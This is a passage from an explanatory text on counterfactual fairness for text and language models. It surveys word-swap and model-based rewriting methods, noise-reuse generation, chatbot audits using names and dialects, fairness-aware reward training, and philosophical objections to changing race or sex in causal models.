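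The method uses tables of paired words for age, disability, race, nationality, gender and religion. It finds all the listed words in a text and replaces them one at a time and in combination. A grammatical parser separates independent clauses so that the method can skip combinations that span them. A grammar checker and language models then filter out unrealistic sentences. The changes are more coherent than before, but they are still limited to the identity words in the tables.

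Lohia measures bias by the flip rate, the share of texts for which at least one counterfactual text gets a different label. Adding counterfactual texts can raise this rate but never lower it. A sentence with three listed words has three single swaps, or seven swaps if combinations are included. If each swap had an independent 5% probability of flipping the label by chance, the flip rate would be 14% with single swaps and 30% with all seven. A higher flip rate may therefore come from hidden bias or just from more attempts. Combined swaps also make the cause of a flip harder to find. If "white man" becomes "black woman" and the label flips, the cause may be race, gender or the combination.

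To produce more flips, Lohia also takes words that an explanation tool identifies as important to the classifier's decision and replaces them with their opposites. "He is a polite white man" can then become "She is a rude black woman", and the method gives the new sentence the same label as the old one for retraining. This is a mistake, because politeness is not a protected attribute. A sentiment classifier trained on such pairs would learn to treat "polite" and "rude" as equivalent. The checks on grammar and realism can't catch this, because the new sentence is fluent.

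### Asking a language model to rewrite the text

Word tables also miss indirect references. Fryer, Axelrod and colleagues (2022), in *Flexible text generation for counterfactual fairness probing*, instead prompted a 137-billion-parameter version of Google's language model LaMDA with a comment and an instruction such as "make this not about Muslims". The model could replace several references consistently, turning headscarves into yarmulkes and Muslim women into Jewish men in the same comment. It also replaced "JPFO", which stands for Jews for the Preservation of Firearms Ownership, with the National Rifle Association.

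The researchers aimed to preserve the comment's correct label and, as far as possible, its meaning. They used only non-toxic originals, because removing a slur from a toxic comment often makes it harmless. They removed mentions of a group but did not add them, to avoid generating new text about people who already suffer abuse. The test therefore measures what happens when a comment is no longer about Muslims, not what happens when it is about another religion instead.

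The model generated up to 16 rewrites of each comment. Software discarded those that differed too much from the original in wording or meaning, or that still seemed to mention the group. Three of the researchers then checked the best remaining candidate. It passed if it was fluent, contained no reference to the group, warranted the same label as the original, and scored at least 2 for closeness in meaning on a scale from 0 to 4.

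For comments about Islam, Fryer and colleagues compared this with deleting the identity words, with a word table that substituted Christianity, and with Polyjuice, a smaller model that its developers had trained specifically to rewrite sentences:

| Method | Fluent | Reference removed | Same label | Passed all four checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 46.6% | 87.6% | 99.5% | 33.0% |
| Word table | 96.5% | 88.7% | 100.0% | 84.5% |
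| Polyjuice | 71.2% | 15.4% | 88.8% | 10.5% |
| LaMDA | 95.7% | 71.1% | 96.3% | 62.3% |

Polyjuice generates varied sentences but is hard to steer towards a particular topic. Given a complaint that an article never mentioned "islam", "islamic" or "Muslim", it changed "Muslim" to "islandic" and left the other two words unchanged.

The word table clearly did better in this comparison, partly because most words about Islam have an obvious Christian counterpart. On smaller samples about Judaism, transgender people and sexual orientation, it did about as well as LaMDA, and both passed between 35% and 51% of the time. Swapping in opposites works badly for the last two topics. People say "transgender athletes" but rarely "cisgender athletes", so an article about cisgender athletes is still implicitly about transgender ones. When LaMDA's top candidate failed, one researcher found an acceptable rewrite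 further down the list about half the time. Counting those would have raised LaMDA's success rate to 75%. Today's models would presumably do better, but someone must still choose among the candidates.

The advantage of free rewriting is variety. Fryer and colleagues scored the accepted rewrites with Perspective API, a widely used toxicity classifier. Replacing Islam with Christianity lowered the toxicity score by 0.08 on average, compared with 0.15 for LaMDA's rewrites and 0.17 for deletion. Fryer and colleagues suggest that the classifier may score any mention of religion as somewhat toxic, which a swap between religions could not reveal.

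That is plausible, but the averages cover different comments, since each method's average includes only its own successes. LaMDA also changed more than religion, replacing "Muslim Brotherhood, Saudi Arabia, Qatar" with "Democrats, Republicans, Supreme court", and "born transgender" with "born left-handed". If the score falls after such a change, the new topic may be the reason. The three raters also noted that being white citizens of Western countries may have shaped their idea of a neutral substitute.

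### Editing the representation and turning it back into text

In Fryer and colleagues' method, the language model determines which parts of a text relate to the attribute. Avitan, Cotterell and colleagues (2024), in *Intervention Lens*, instead used the geometry of the model's embeddings. They converted each online biography from the *Bias in Bios* data into a vector, changed the gender encoded in the vector, and used a second model to turn the result back into words. The second model drafts a text, converts the draft into a vector, compares it with the changed vector and revises the draft, up to 20 times.

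To change a man's biography into a woman's, the first method adjusted men's vectors so that their average and spread matched those of women's vectors. A stronger version pushed the vectors further in the same direction. A third method used LEACE to erase gender. All three methods are meant to leave everything else the vector encodes unchanged.

Avitan and colleagues paid five native English speakers to judge the resulting biographies. The basic shift raised the share of men's biographies that the speakers took to be about women from 10% to 86%, and the share of women's biographies they took to be about men from 3% to 82%. Avitan and colleagues found no significant loss of grammatical quality, and readability fell only when women's biographies were changed to be about men.

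After LEACE erased gender from the vectors, readers took 66% of the women's biographies to be about men, up from 11%, and found only 8% unclear. The text usually read as male even though LEACE had moved the vectors to a midpoint between the sexes. A neutral vector can still produce gendered text because the model that writes the text has to select a pronoun.

The rewriting also changed qualifications. When it turned male doctors into women, it often changed "Dr." to "Ms". Words such as "developer" and "managers" became more common when it turned women into men. The strongest shift turned one Florida lawyer with a general practice into a woman who handled family law and child custody. Some numbers and places changed too, because the second model reconstructs text imperfectly.

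The method has no evidence that such changes are realistic for this lawyer, although a woman in the same position might have been steered into family law. It moves men's vectors to where women's vectors lie as a group, and as the table of correlations ρ showed, matching the groups does not determine what would have happened to any individual. The change from "Dr." to "Ms" is harmful in an employer's test, because a lower score might be due to the missing doctorate rather than to gender.

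Individually unreliable rewrites can still be useful as training data. Avitan and colleagues added them to the training data of a classifier that predicts occupations. The typical difference between men's and women's true positive rates fell from 14.3 percentage points to 12.1 with the basic shift and 10.6 with the stronger one, with little change in accuracy. Removing the gender words instead reduced it to 11.2. Only the stronger shift, which adds the most stereotypes, did better than removing the words, by less than a point.

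### Translating between dialects

Dialect pairs, such as the 2,019 tweets that Hofmann and colleagues used, keep the message the same but change the grammar and spelling. To check the pairs, researchers usually ask native speakers to confirm that both versions are natural and mean the same thing.

Exact equivalence between dialects is hard to achieve. The habitual "be" of African American English, for example, has no exact counterpart in the standard dialect. "He is working" resembles "He be working" word for word but refers to the present moment, while "He usually works" keeps the meaning but adds the word "usually". A translator has to decide whether similar wording or similar meaning matters more. A poor translation may also contain errors that no speaker would make, and a model may score the text lower because of those errors rather than the dialect.

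Anthis and colleagues object that a realistic change of group would alter more than the wording. This objection is sound if the question is how someone would write had they grown up in another community. It is weaker against an experiment that tests only whether a model penalises the dialect, because such an experiment keeps the topic fixed on purpose.

### Holding a language model's randomness fixed

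All these methods produce a new text without abduction, the step that infers the background variables U from the original text. Some newer methods include this step by treating the random choices a language model makes while writing as U.

A language model writes one token at a time by computing a probability for each possible next token and drawing one at random according to those probabilities. The Gumbel-max trick is an equivalent way to make the draw. It adds a random number to the logarithm of each token's probability and picks the token with the largest total. If the random numbers come independently from the standard Gumbel distribution, each token is picked with exactly the probability the model gave it. The prompt and the random numbers, or noise, then fully determine the text. Keeping the noise and changing the prompt therefore shows what the model would have written for the new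 prompt.

Suppose a model, told that it is writing as a woman, gives "helped" a probability of 0.6 and "led" 0.4 as the next word. Told that it is writing as a man, it reverses these. The woman's letter contains "helped". Both of the following sets of noise are consistent with that:

| Noise for "helped" and "led" | Totals as a woman | Totals as a man |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.2 | 0.39 and −0.72, so "helped" | −0.02 and −0.31, so "helped" |
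| 0.2 and 0.4 | −0.31 and −0.52, so "helped" | −0.72 and −0.11, so "led" |

Across all the noise that would have produced "helped" in the woman's letter, the man's letter also contains "helped" with probability 0.4/0.6, or two thirds. A fresh draw would produce it only 40% of the time. Reusing the noise therefore keeps the new text closer to the old one. It changes a word only if the new prompt makes some other word more likely relative to the original word, a property statisticians call counterfactual stability.

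Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, applied the idea to texts that a language model had just generated, so they knew the noise exactly. They used Llama 3 to generate census records of fictional people, then changed each person's sex and regenerated the rest of the record with the same noise. Income stayed the same or fell for most of the men changed to women, and stayed the same or rose for most of the women changed to men. The original records had the same median income for both sexes, so comparing medians would not have shown the effect.

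The method can also separate causal paths. Chatzi and colleagues first regenerated income alone, with occupation and the other details held fixed, and then let those details change as well. The effect varied more from person to person when the other details could change. These results reflect causal relationships as the model represents them, which the researchers warn may not match the ones people believe in. The sample was also small, with 114 invented people.

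An applicant's letter has no recorded noise, but *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues, 2024) showed how to infer it from an existing text. The token that appears at each position must have had the highest total, so the algorithm randomly draws noise from the values that satisfy this condition. It then reuses this noise in a model with altered parameters or activations, rather than an altered prompt.

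One study checked its results by measuring how much of the text had changed. In one test, a model continued the openings of random Wikipedia sentences unrelated to the Louvre. Editing the model's parameters to move the Louvre from Paris to Rome still typically changed 10% to 15% of each text, measured by edit distance. In 75 sentences that did mention the museum, the edit moved it to Rome only 54.6% of the time. Steering biographies of professors from male to female turned one assistant professor of education in Chicago into a microbiologist in San Francisco. In another case, the steering had the opposite effect and changed "she" to "he".

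Ravfogel and colleagues attribute such drift partly to side effects of the edits and partly to small differences that accumulate, since each new token affects all later ones. The noise is also tied to a position in the text, so if the new version contains one extra token, every later token gets the noise that the algorithm inferred for its neighbour.

Even with a perfect edit, the counterfactual text would depend on how the program draws words at random, and no data can settle which method is right. The Gumbel-max trick is one way to draw "helped" 60% of the time. A program could instead pick a single random number between 0 and 1, and write "helped" for a woman if it is below 0.6 and for a man if it is above 0.6. Each word would appear with the right probability, but a man would never write "helped" where the woman did. The problem of ρ therefore arises for a computer program as well as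 for a person.

Ravfogel and colleagues defend their choice of mechanism by citing its stability and a theorem that, if every option gets independent random noise of the same kind, the noise must follow the Gumbel distribution. They acknowledge that other mechanisms are also stable and may give different counterfactuals. The developer of a language model can at least decide which mechanism to use, which no one can do for a human writer.

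McNichols, Scarlatos and colleagues (2026), in *Gumbel Machine*, have since applied the method to writing by people, though not to protected attributes. They wanted to show students better versions of their own essays, so they inferred the noise from each original as if a language model had written it, then asked for a version with a higher mark. The noise is multiplied by a setting β, and a larger β keeps the new essay closer to the original.

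They separately measured how similar the new essay was to the original and whether a scoring model gave it the intended mark. On summaries by American schoolchildren, their method reached a similarity of 0.39 and an agreement with the intended marks of 0.67, where 1 would be perfect on both. A method that identified and replaced key words had a higher similarity, 0.50, but an agreement of only 0.10. A rewrite can stay close to the original because it fails to make the requested change. Adjusting β is practical, but when β differs from 1 the program no longer replays the noise it inferred, so it produces a similar text rather than the counterfactual the causal model implies.

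If an employer applied this to Emily's letter, the inferred noise would stand for everything about the letter that the model did not predict from the prompt, mixing her skill and history with luck. If the prompt doesn't fully account for how gender shapes a letter, the rest of gender's influence also goes into the noise. Replaying that noise with the prompt changed to "a man" could then produce a letter that still mentions her maternity leave.

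## Testing and training language models with counterfactual prompts

An employer can test a chatbot by sending it the same request twice, signed "Emily" the first time and "Thomas" the second, and comparing the answers. The employer doesn't have to work out what Emily would have written as a man, so the test requires no structural equations. However, it shows only how the chatbot reacts to a name, so it can't establish counterfactual fairness.

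### How an audit works

Most audits follow the same steps:

1. Fix a task, such as estimating a candidate's salary or giving career advice.
2. Write versions of the prompt that differ only in a sign of the person's group. This may be a name, a statement such as "I'm a Black person", or the dialect of the message.
3. Collect many answers to each version, because a language model usually picks its words partly at random.
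4. Compare the answers across versions.

Answers to counterfactual prompts are easy to compare when each is a salary or a yes or no. Open-ended answers are harder to compare because two paragraphs of advice may share few words and still recommend the same thing, or be nearly identical except that one implies the reader can't manage a budget. An auditor has to decide which differences count, such as those in accuracy, tone or the job recommended, and then find people or another model to judge them.

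The auditor also needs to know how much answers vary when nothing about the person changes. Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2024), in *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, give the example of a request for projects in "ECE", which ChatGPT sometimes took to mean education and sometimes engineering. Suppose that it chooses engineering with probability p for John and q for Mary, and that an auditor draws one answer for each. The pair fits the stereotype (engineering for John, education for Mary) with probability p(1 − q), and reverses it with probability (1 − p)q. The difference is

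p(1 − q) − (1 − p)q = p − q.

If both probabilities are 50%, a quarter of the pairs fit the stereotype even though the name has no effect. Another quarter reverse it, so the net rate is zero. If John's probability is 60% and Mary's is 50%, the rates are 30% and 20%, and the net rate is 10%. With 100 answers per name, the standard error of that estimate is about 7 percentage points, so an auditor could easily miss the gap. With 400, it is about 3.5 points. But if a model follows the stereotype on some requests and reverses it on others, the two effects can cancel in the average net rate.

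Comparisons of lists also need a baseline, because a model can give different lists for the same prompt. *Before a Human Reads the Name* asked models to recommend jobs for male and female versions of the same résumé. It measured overlap as the number of job titles on both lists divided by the number on either, so two lists of five that share three titles have an overlap of 3/7, or 0.43. For GPT-4o mini in the role of an ordinary recruiter, the average was 0.37. This low overlap may be mostly chance rather than unequal treatment. In a small test on eight other résumés, two lists from an identical prompt overlapped by only 0.517, and lists for men and women overlapped by 0.527.

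### What audits of names and stated identities have found

Eloundou and colleagues at OpenAI used real ChatGPT conversations. ChatGPT can remember a user's name, so they took the first message of a chat and generated new replies as if the user had a different name. They could not replay whole conversations, because a different first reply might have led the user to write something else. The study covered six models, two genders, four racial or ethnic groups and 66 common tasks. A language model compared the replies and judged whether the differences reinforced a harmful stereotype. Its judgements agreed well with people's for gender, but less well for race.

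The net rate of harmful gender stereotypes was below 0.1% for every model. It was higher in open-ended tasks, especially story writing, where the older GPT-3.5 Turbo exceeded 2%. The other models averaged below 1% on every task. Ratings for race were generally lower than for gender, with exceptions such as restaurant recommendations, where a model might suggest an Asian restaurant to a user with an Asian-sounding name. The researchers found no significant difference in the quality of replies.

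These results are reassuring for ordinary chat, but Eloundou and colleagues acknowledge that changing the name can't detect bias related to how different groups write or what they ask about. If a woman's messages read as female, any bias triggered by her writing will be present under either name.

Effects in hiring have been more noticeable, though still modest. *Before a Human Reads the Name* made 29,808 versions of its 2,484 résumés and tested five models on them. The salary estimates that favoured men by 1% to 3% came from prompts that told the models to consider the entire profile. When the prompts included the whole résumé but told the models to use only the name, the gap grew in eight of the ten combinations of model and recruiter role. For Mistral in the role of an ordinary recruiter, it rose from 2.1% to 4.3%. This instruction may itself lead a model to rely on the name, so the larger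 figure is a poor guide to normal use.

Telling the models to act as a senior expert with fairness training did not reliably help. Across 15 combinations of model and instruction, it narrowed the gap in seven, widened it in two and made no significant difference in six. Race had less consistent effects than gender. When the models acted as an ordinary recruiter, each model's 30 comparisons between racial groups included 19 significant differences for GPT-3.5, five for Mistral and none for Llama.

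Other hiring audits have found the opposite pattern for gender. The models Karvonen and Marks tested favoured women and Black candidates in interview decisions. *Before a Human Reads the Name* cites a 2025 audit by An and colleagues, in which a GPT model scored about 361,000 résumés, rating women higher but Black men lower. These results can all be true, since a model could recommend women for interviews more often and still suggest lower salaries for them. An employer that checks only interview decisions would miss the salary gap.

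Sorokovikova and colleagues (2025) also found that the size of the bias depended on the type of output. Bias was most pronounced in salary negotiation advice and negligible in answers to benchmark questions. The largest measured biases tend to come from forced choices, as in the résumé comparisons where models could not declare a tie.

In *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction*, Amiri-Margavi, Gholami Davodi and colleagues (2026) examined the tone of language models' career advice. They sent 30 requests to GPT-4 and Llama 3.1, writing each one as eight kinds of user, with introductions such as "I am a younger male immigrant professional". Neither model refused any request. GPT-4 used more hedging words, such as "might" and "perhaps", with younger US-born men than with older US-born women, with average hedging scores of 0.73 and 0.40 (p = 0.012). Llama's advice was less positive for older immigrant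 women than for younger immigrant men, scoring 0.55 and 0.75 on a scale from −1 to 1 (p = 0.047).

The hedging gap is at most half a word per answer, and it is hard to say whether cautious advice is worse. The evidence that identity caused the gap is also weak, because the researchers collected only one answer to each prompt and so could not measure how much answers vary when the prompt stays the same. They compared every pair of identities, which gives 112 tests of hedging and sentiment across the two models. Even if identity had no effect, we would expect five or six of these tests to have p-values below 0.05. The paper's lists of the largest differences contain three such p-values. Amiri-Margavi and colleagues describe their results as exploratory, and other researchers would need to replicate them before anyone should rely on them.

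### When naming the group distorts the result

People seldom introduce themselves as "a younger male immigrant professional", so a model's response to such a phrase may depend on how unusual it is. *Template-Based Probes Are Imperfect Lenses for Counterfactual Bias Evaluation in LLMs* (Kohankhaki, Emerson and colleagues, 2026) reports evidence of this kind of problem.

Researchers used template sentences with a blank for a racial group, such as one that begins "Everything I know about ... culture". They filled the blank with each of six groups and had models classify the sentences as positive, neutral or negative. For each group, they calculated how often a model misclassified positive or neutral sentences as negative, then subtracted the average rate across all groups. A score above zero suggests that the model is biased against the group.

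On one set of templates, most of the ten models fine-tuned for the task scored above zero for White people. All ten were also less likely than average to misclassify sentences about White people as positive. Two other sets gave broadly similar results, as did prompting models without fine-tuning.

Kohankhaki and colleagues think the templates are a more likely explanation for this result than prejudice in the models against White people. American writers often mention a person's race only when the person is not White, so "Black president" is a common phrase but "White president" is not. Linguists call the group that goes unstated "unmarked". A template that spells out "White" therefore produces an odd sentence, and a model may misclassify it for that reason.

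The researchers found similar irregularities for unmarked groups in gender and sexuality, which supports this explanation. But they present the explanation as a conjecture, because testing it directly would require training a model from scratch on text that labels every group consistently. Surprise alone is not a reason to dismiss a gap. Sentences about African Americans often showed the same pattern as those about White people, and the templates can't show whether that gap is also an artefact.

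Kohankhaki and colleagues suggest testing unmarked versions alongside marked ones, so that an auditor compares "a White CEO" with "a CEO" as well as with "a Black CEO". A neutral placeholder could also help isolate the effect of naming a race. Neither is a perfect control, because a model may associate "a CEO" with a mixture of groups. Where possible, they prefer to use real text and learn the group from records or self-reports, so that nobody has to insert a label.

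### Why reward training can widen the gap

Developers usually train a chatbot with reinforcement learning after it has learned to predict text. The chatbot writes answers, a separate reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The reward model has learned from people's preferences between answers.

Eloundou and colleagues found that harmful stereotypes were about 3 to 12 times as common before this stage as after it. Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, found that it can also make things worse. They call a chatbot counterfactually invariant if its answers to two prompts that differ only in the group have the same substance and tone, even if names and pronouns differ.

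They studied a common training method called GRPO (group relative policy optimisation). For each prompt, the chatbot writes a batch of answers, 16 in this case. GRPO subtracts the batch's average score from each answer's score and divides the result by the batch's standard deviation. The chatbot then learns to write more answers like those that scored above average.

Suppose that a woman and a man ask for the same advice, and the chatbot gives each of them a warm answer half the time and a brisk list half the time. An invented reward model scores the answers like this:

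| Answer | Score when a woman asks | Score when a man asks |
|---|---|---|
| Warm | 6 | 7 |
| Brisk list | 4 | 9 |

The average rewards are 5 for the woman and 8 for the man. GRPO ignores that difference because it compares each answer only with other answers to the same prompt. The warm answer scores above average for the woman, and the list scores above average for the man. The chatbot will therefore learn to be warm to women and give lists to men, although it started by treating them alike.

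Demir and colleagues looked for this effect in a real reward model, Skywork. They gave it the same answers and changed only the race or gender in the prompt. Scores were about 0.24 points higher on average when the prompt mentioned a White person or a man, but this difference wouldn't affect GRPO training. Answers also scored higher with the kind of prompt they were written for, by about 0.09 points for race and 0.15 for gender. This second difference does affect GRPO training, which therefore rewards the chatbot for tailoring answers to the race or gender in the prompt.

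The researchers tested four ways of connecting the two prompts during training:

1. Response matching penalises the chatbot for giving the next word different probabilities under the two prompts, when the answer so far is the same.
2. Reward symmetrisation scores each answer under both prompts, after swapping words such as "she" and "he", and uses the average.
3. Reward expectation matching penalises a difference between the average scores for the two prompts.
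4. Transformed reward expectation matching takes the answers written for each person, swaps the gendered words where necessary, and compares both sets under the same prompt.

In the example, symmetrisation gives both answers 6.5, so the chatbot no longer scores higher by treating the two people differently. But averaging can reward inconsistency, since an answer that scores 10 and 2 beats one that scores 5 and 5.

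Reward expectation matching has a different flaw because it can produce the same difference whether or not the chatbot treats the woman and the man alike. When it treats them alike, the averages are 5 and 8. If it later gives her only warm answers and him only lists, the averages become 6 and 9, and the difference is still 3. The fourth method avoids this by scoring both sets of answers under each prompt. When the treatment is equal, both sets average 5 under the woman's prompt and 8 under the man's, so there is no penalty. After the change, her answers average 6 and his average 4 under her prompt, while hers average 7 and his average 9 under his prompt. The gap of 2 under each prompt reflects a real difference in the answers.

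The training data came from 2,582 pairs of prompts that differed in gender or in whether a person was Black or White. A language model sorted the pairs using a policy the researchers developed with experts. The model labelled 1,737 pairs "invariant", such as requests for cooking instructions, and 379 "dependent", such as requests for notable female or male filmmakers. Dependent pairs are asymmetric counterfactuals, because good answers to the two prompts have to differ. For the other 466, such as requests for advice before a blind date, the answers could differ or stay the same. The main experiments trained only on invariant pairs.

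The chatbot was a small Qwen model that the researchers had first fine-tuned on conversations without references to people. It began with little bias but was not very helpful. Ordinary GRPO made it more helpful, but widened its gaps in yes-or-no decisions and lowered its scores for consistent substance, tone and assumed ability. All four alternatives improved helpfulness by a similar amount and added less bias, though none preserved the starting model's invariance. The fourth got the best scores for open-ended answers.

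Models trained with response matching did well on multiple-choice tests but poorly on open-ended answers. When asked about the role of a "male change management executive", one such model listed tasks such as managing risk and running workshops. For a female executive, it described her as an "inclusion champion" and wrote that women excel because of their empathy. The probabilities for each next word were very similar under the two prompts, but small differences accumulated over a long answer. Counterfactual texts generated by reusing a language model's noise drift in a similar way.

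The scores for open-ended answers are limited by how they were produced. Three language models rated each answer in isolation and had to predict how it would change for the other group, without being given the chatbot's actual answer for that group. Agreement among the three models was only fair after correcting for chance. When the researchers also trained on a mixture of prompts that included dependent ones, the fourth method kept the quality of dependent answers close to the starting model's, but its gap in yes-or-no decisions ended as large as with ordinary GRPO.

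The conflict with OpenAI's result may arise because the models started with different amounts of bias. OpenAI's models had learned from web text and gave erratic answers before reinforcement learning. Demir and colleagues began with a model that they had deliberately made insensitive to groups, so there was little bias to remove and much room to add it. The studies also used different reward signals and measured different things. Because reinforcement learning can reduce or increase bias, developers have to measure bias before and after training.

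### Fixing the facts or steering the activations

Some methods do not change how the language model is trained. *Causally Fair Generation with Large Language Models* (Okanović, Hoefler and Plečko, 2026) controls the facts a model writes about. Suppose an analyst wants invented stories about job applicants to test an employment service. She supplies each applicant's sex and age, and the model fills in education, employment and salary. She wants sex to have no direct effect on employment or salary, but allows effects through education.

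The method identifies these variables in the request and estimates from survey data how they are related. It then takes a causal graph from a library or has a language model propose one, and the analyst chooses which effects to remove. A program adjusts the survey data to remove them, draws values for education, employment and salary, and puts these values in the prompt. The language model only has to turn these facts into a story, and a final check confirms that the story states them correctly.

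The researchers tested the method with four language models on three real surveys and one artificial population. When they removed every effect, the remaining differences between groups were statistically indistinguishable from zero in all 20 comparisons. When they allowed effects through education, part of the salary gap remained, as intended.

That success is less surprising given that the prompt dictates the facts. The method does not stop a model from describing a woman on a given salary as "supportive" and a man on the same salary as "decisive", and Okanović and colleagues acknowledge that their stories may still contain stereotypes. When the attribute changes, the program adjusts each person's values so that their rank stays the same. This is the assumption that ρ = 1 in the cover-letter example. An employer could use the method to invent applicants, but not to judge Emily's letter,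 because its facts are already fixed.

In *A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering*, Anderson, Wang and Visweswaran (2026) instead edit a model's activations, as Karvonen and Marks did. They propose the method for text and tables but have tested it only on two tabular datasets, one on urinary infections in young children and the other on reoffending by defendants in Florida. The protected attribute was race.

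They first made a counterfactual version of each record, either by changing only the race field or by asking a language model to change whatever else race might affect. They then subtracted one version's activations at a single layer from the other's to get a direction. They added a multiple of this direction to the model's activations as it ran, to try to cancel the effect of race.

They learned four directions, one for each combination of dataset and type of counterfactual, and tested each on both datasets. The effect of race on the predicted probabilities fell in seven of the eight tests. The two directions learned by changing only the race field reduced the effect by 9 to 15 percentage points in three tests but increased it by about 17 points in the fourth. One of these directions also reduced accuracy by 4 to 6 points. The two directions learned from the language model's records reduced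 the effect by 2 to 9 points, usually without a significant loss of accuracy.

When two records differ only in the race field, deleting that field would eliminate the effect of race, because the model would receive identical records. Steering would be more useful if it also removed effects that run through other variables, but it mostly reduced the direct effect. Anderson and colleagues' choice of layer is also questionable. Disabling that layer removed only 1.6% of the effect of race, which is weak evidence that the model represents race there.

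### Tests that need no pairs

All these audits depend on someone's idea of how a prompt should change. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) describes an alternative that uses real texts, each labelled with the attribute and the correct answer. For example, an employer could compare a model's scores for letters written by women with its scores for letters written by men. This comparison would include differences in style and topic that changing a name leaves out.

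Let X(a) be the letter that a person would have written with attribute a. A model f is counterfactually invariant if f(X(a)) = f(X(a′)) for every pair of values a and a′ and almost every person. Nobody observes both letters, so an employer can't check this directly. But an invariant model can use only the parts of a letter that the attribute does not affect, and an employer can test for some consequences of this in ordinary data.

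Those consequences depend on whether the text causes the label or the label causes the text. If the label is a manager's decision to invite an applicant after reading the letter, the text causes the label. In that case, the parts of a letter that gender does not affect have the same distribution for women and men, and so do the scores of an invariant model, which means the model satisfies demographic parity.

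Now suppose the label is whether the applicant has sales experience, which affects what the letter says. If men in the data are more likely to have experience, even the parts of a letter that gender does not affect will differ on average between women and men, because they reflect experience. Those parts have the same distribution for women and men only among applicants with the same label, so an invariant model satisfies equalized odds instead.

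Veitch and colleagues prove three results of this kind:

| Direction | Further conditions | What an invariant model must satisfy |
|---|---|---|
| The label causes the text | None beyond the causal graph | Equalized odds |
| The text causes the label | A hidden common cause may link the attribute and the label, but the data are not selected on them | Demographic parity |
| The text causes the label | The data may be selected on the attribute and the label, but no hidden common cause links them, and the association is purely spurious | Equalized odds |

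Selection means that a text's chance of being in the data depends on the attribute and the label, as in an archive that kept letters from all men but only from successful women. An association is purely spurious if, given the attribute and the parts of the text that the attribute does not affect, the rest of the text gives no further information about the label. None of the graphs includes an effect of gender on how much experience a person has. Path-specific definitions address that situation.

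A developer can also train a model to meet the appropriate condition by adding a penalty for the distance between the two groups' score distributions, either overall or separately for each label. This method needs no counterfactual texts, unlike the logit pairing that Garg and colleagues used, but the developer has to know the direction of causation to choose the right penalty. The wrong one may fail to make the model invariant or may make it discard useful information. In the sales example, forcing demographic parity would make the model ignore some real evidence of experience.

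These results establish only that invariance implies the group criterion. In the equivalences that Anthis and Veitch found, the group criterion also implies invariance, but only if the effects of the attribute never exactly cancel. Anthis and Veitch also show that fairness need not reduce accuracy when accuracy is measured on unbiased data, which in hiring would mean actual performance rather than biased managers' ratings.

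Without such an assumption, passing a group test does not prove that a model is invariant. In Silva's counterexample, scores satisfy demographic parity because their distribution is the same for women and men, but gender still changes individual scores. Veitch and colleagues add that a test can miss effects if the data lack some values of the attribute, or if the causal graph omits a common cause of the attribute and the text. A model that fails the test is not invariant, provided the graph is right and chance can't explain the gap between groups.

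## Objections: what it means to change race or gender, and when equal outputs are wrong

Counterfactual fairness and counterfactual invariance both refer to the letter a person would have written if their race or gender had been different. Some critics doubt that this idea makes sense. Others object to requiring equal outputs, because a good answer should sometimes depend on a person's group.

### Race as more than a trait

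In a 1984 sketch on the American television programme *Saturday Night Live*, the comedian Eddie Murphy puts on white make-up and goes out in New York. A shop gives him a free newspaper, and a bank lends him $50,000 without collateral. The sketch resembles an audit study, in which researchers present employers or sellers with matched applicants of different races. Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, argues that such studies do not isolate the effect of race alone, because there is no such effect to isolate. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

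1. To find the effect of race alone on a decision, one must compare people who are identical except for race.
2. Race is not a bodily trait. It is a social status that slavery, segregation and other practices created, and it shapes people's schooling, their neighbourhoods and how others interpret their achievements.
3. Changing someone's race would therefore change much else that matters to the decision. If everything else stays fixed, all that changes is an outward sign, such as skin colour.
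4. Disliking a bare sign would be like disliking freckles, which may be irrational or unkind but is not racial discrimination.
5. The effect of race alone therefore cannot be what makes a decision discriminatory.

Kohler-Hausmann still accepts audit studies as evidence of discrimination. In her view, they persuade people because most of us already believe that applicants with the same credentials deserve the same treatment. A difference in outcomes does not show discrimination by itself. In a lawsuit against Harvard, the plaintiffs' expert calculated that an Asian-American applicant with a 25% chance of admission would have had more than a 95% chance if treated as African American. Someone who accepts that figure, she writes, still has to decide whether the difference is wrong.

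The first premise describes a common way of thinking about discrimination. *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (2025) similarly frames discrimination as a question of how someone would have fared "had their race and only their race been different". But the premise does not describe counterfactual fairness, which lets everything that race influences, including education and wording, change along with it. Kusner and colleagues therefore need a causal graph that separates race from the things it influences, but not a Black applicant and a white applicant with identical lives.

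### Sex and its supposed effects

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, argue that such graphs wrongly assume modularity, which means that it is possible to change one causal relationship in a graph without changing the others.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann use religion to illustrate the problem. Suppose a graph has one arrow from "Catholic" to attending Sunday Mass and another to believing that the Pope is infallible. Modularity implies that if all Catholics went to a synagogue on Saturdays instead, being Catholic would still mean the same thing and have the same other effects. They find this absurd because going to Mass is part of what makes someone's religion Catholicism, just as hydrogen is part of water, and not a separate event that Catholicism causes.

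They apply the same reasoning to sex in the Berkeley admissions case:

1. A causal graph treats sex as separate from its effects, so changing an effect leaves sex as it was.
2. Some of these supposed effects, such as more men than women applying to study mathematics, are part of what sex means as a social category.
3. Changing them would change the category itself, and with it the way sex affects other things.
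4. The graph therefore misrepresents sex, and effects calculated from it may reveal little about discrimination in the actual world.

The argument is stronger against predictions about a whole society, such as how a university would treat women if equal numbers of men and women applied to study mathematics, than against a question about one applicant. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann accept that an individual Catholic can reject the Pope without changing what Catholicism is. Likewise, most people's ideas about men and women would have stayed the same if Emily had been a man, so a graph can hold those ideas fixed when describing her case. The resulting effect would include the social meaning of being a woman, so it would not be the effect of "sex on its own", but an employer worried about bias presumably wants to include that meaning.

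Hu and Kohler-Hausmann suggest replacing causal graphs with diagrams that show which social facts make up a category. They do not say how to decide which facts belong in the diagram, so an employer could not yet use one to test a model.

### Which alternative world, and who chooses it

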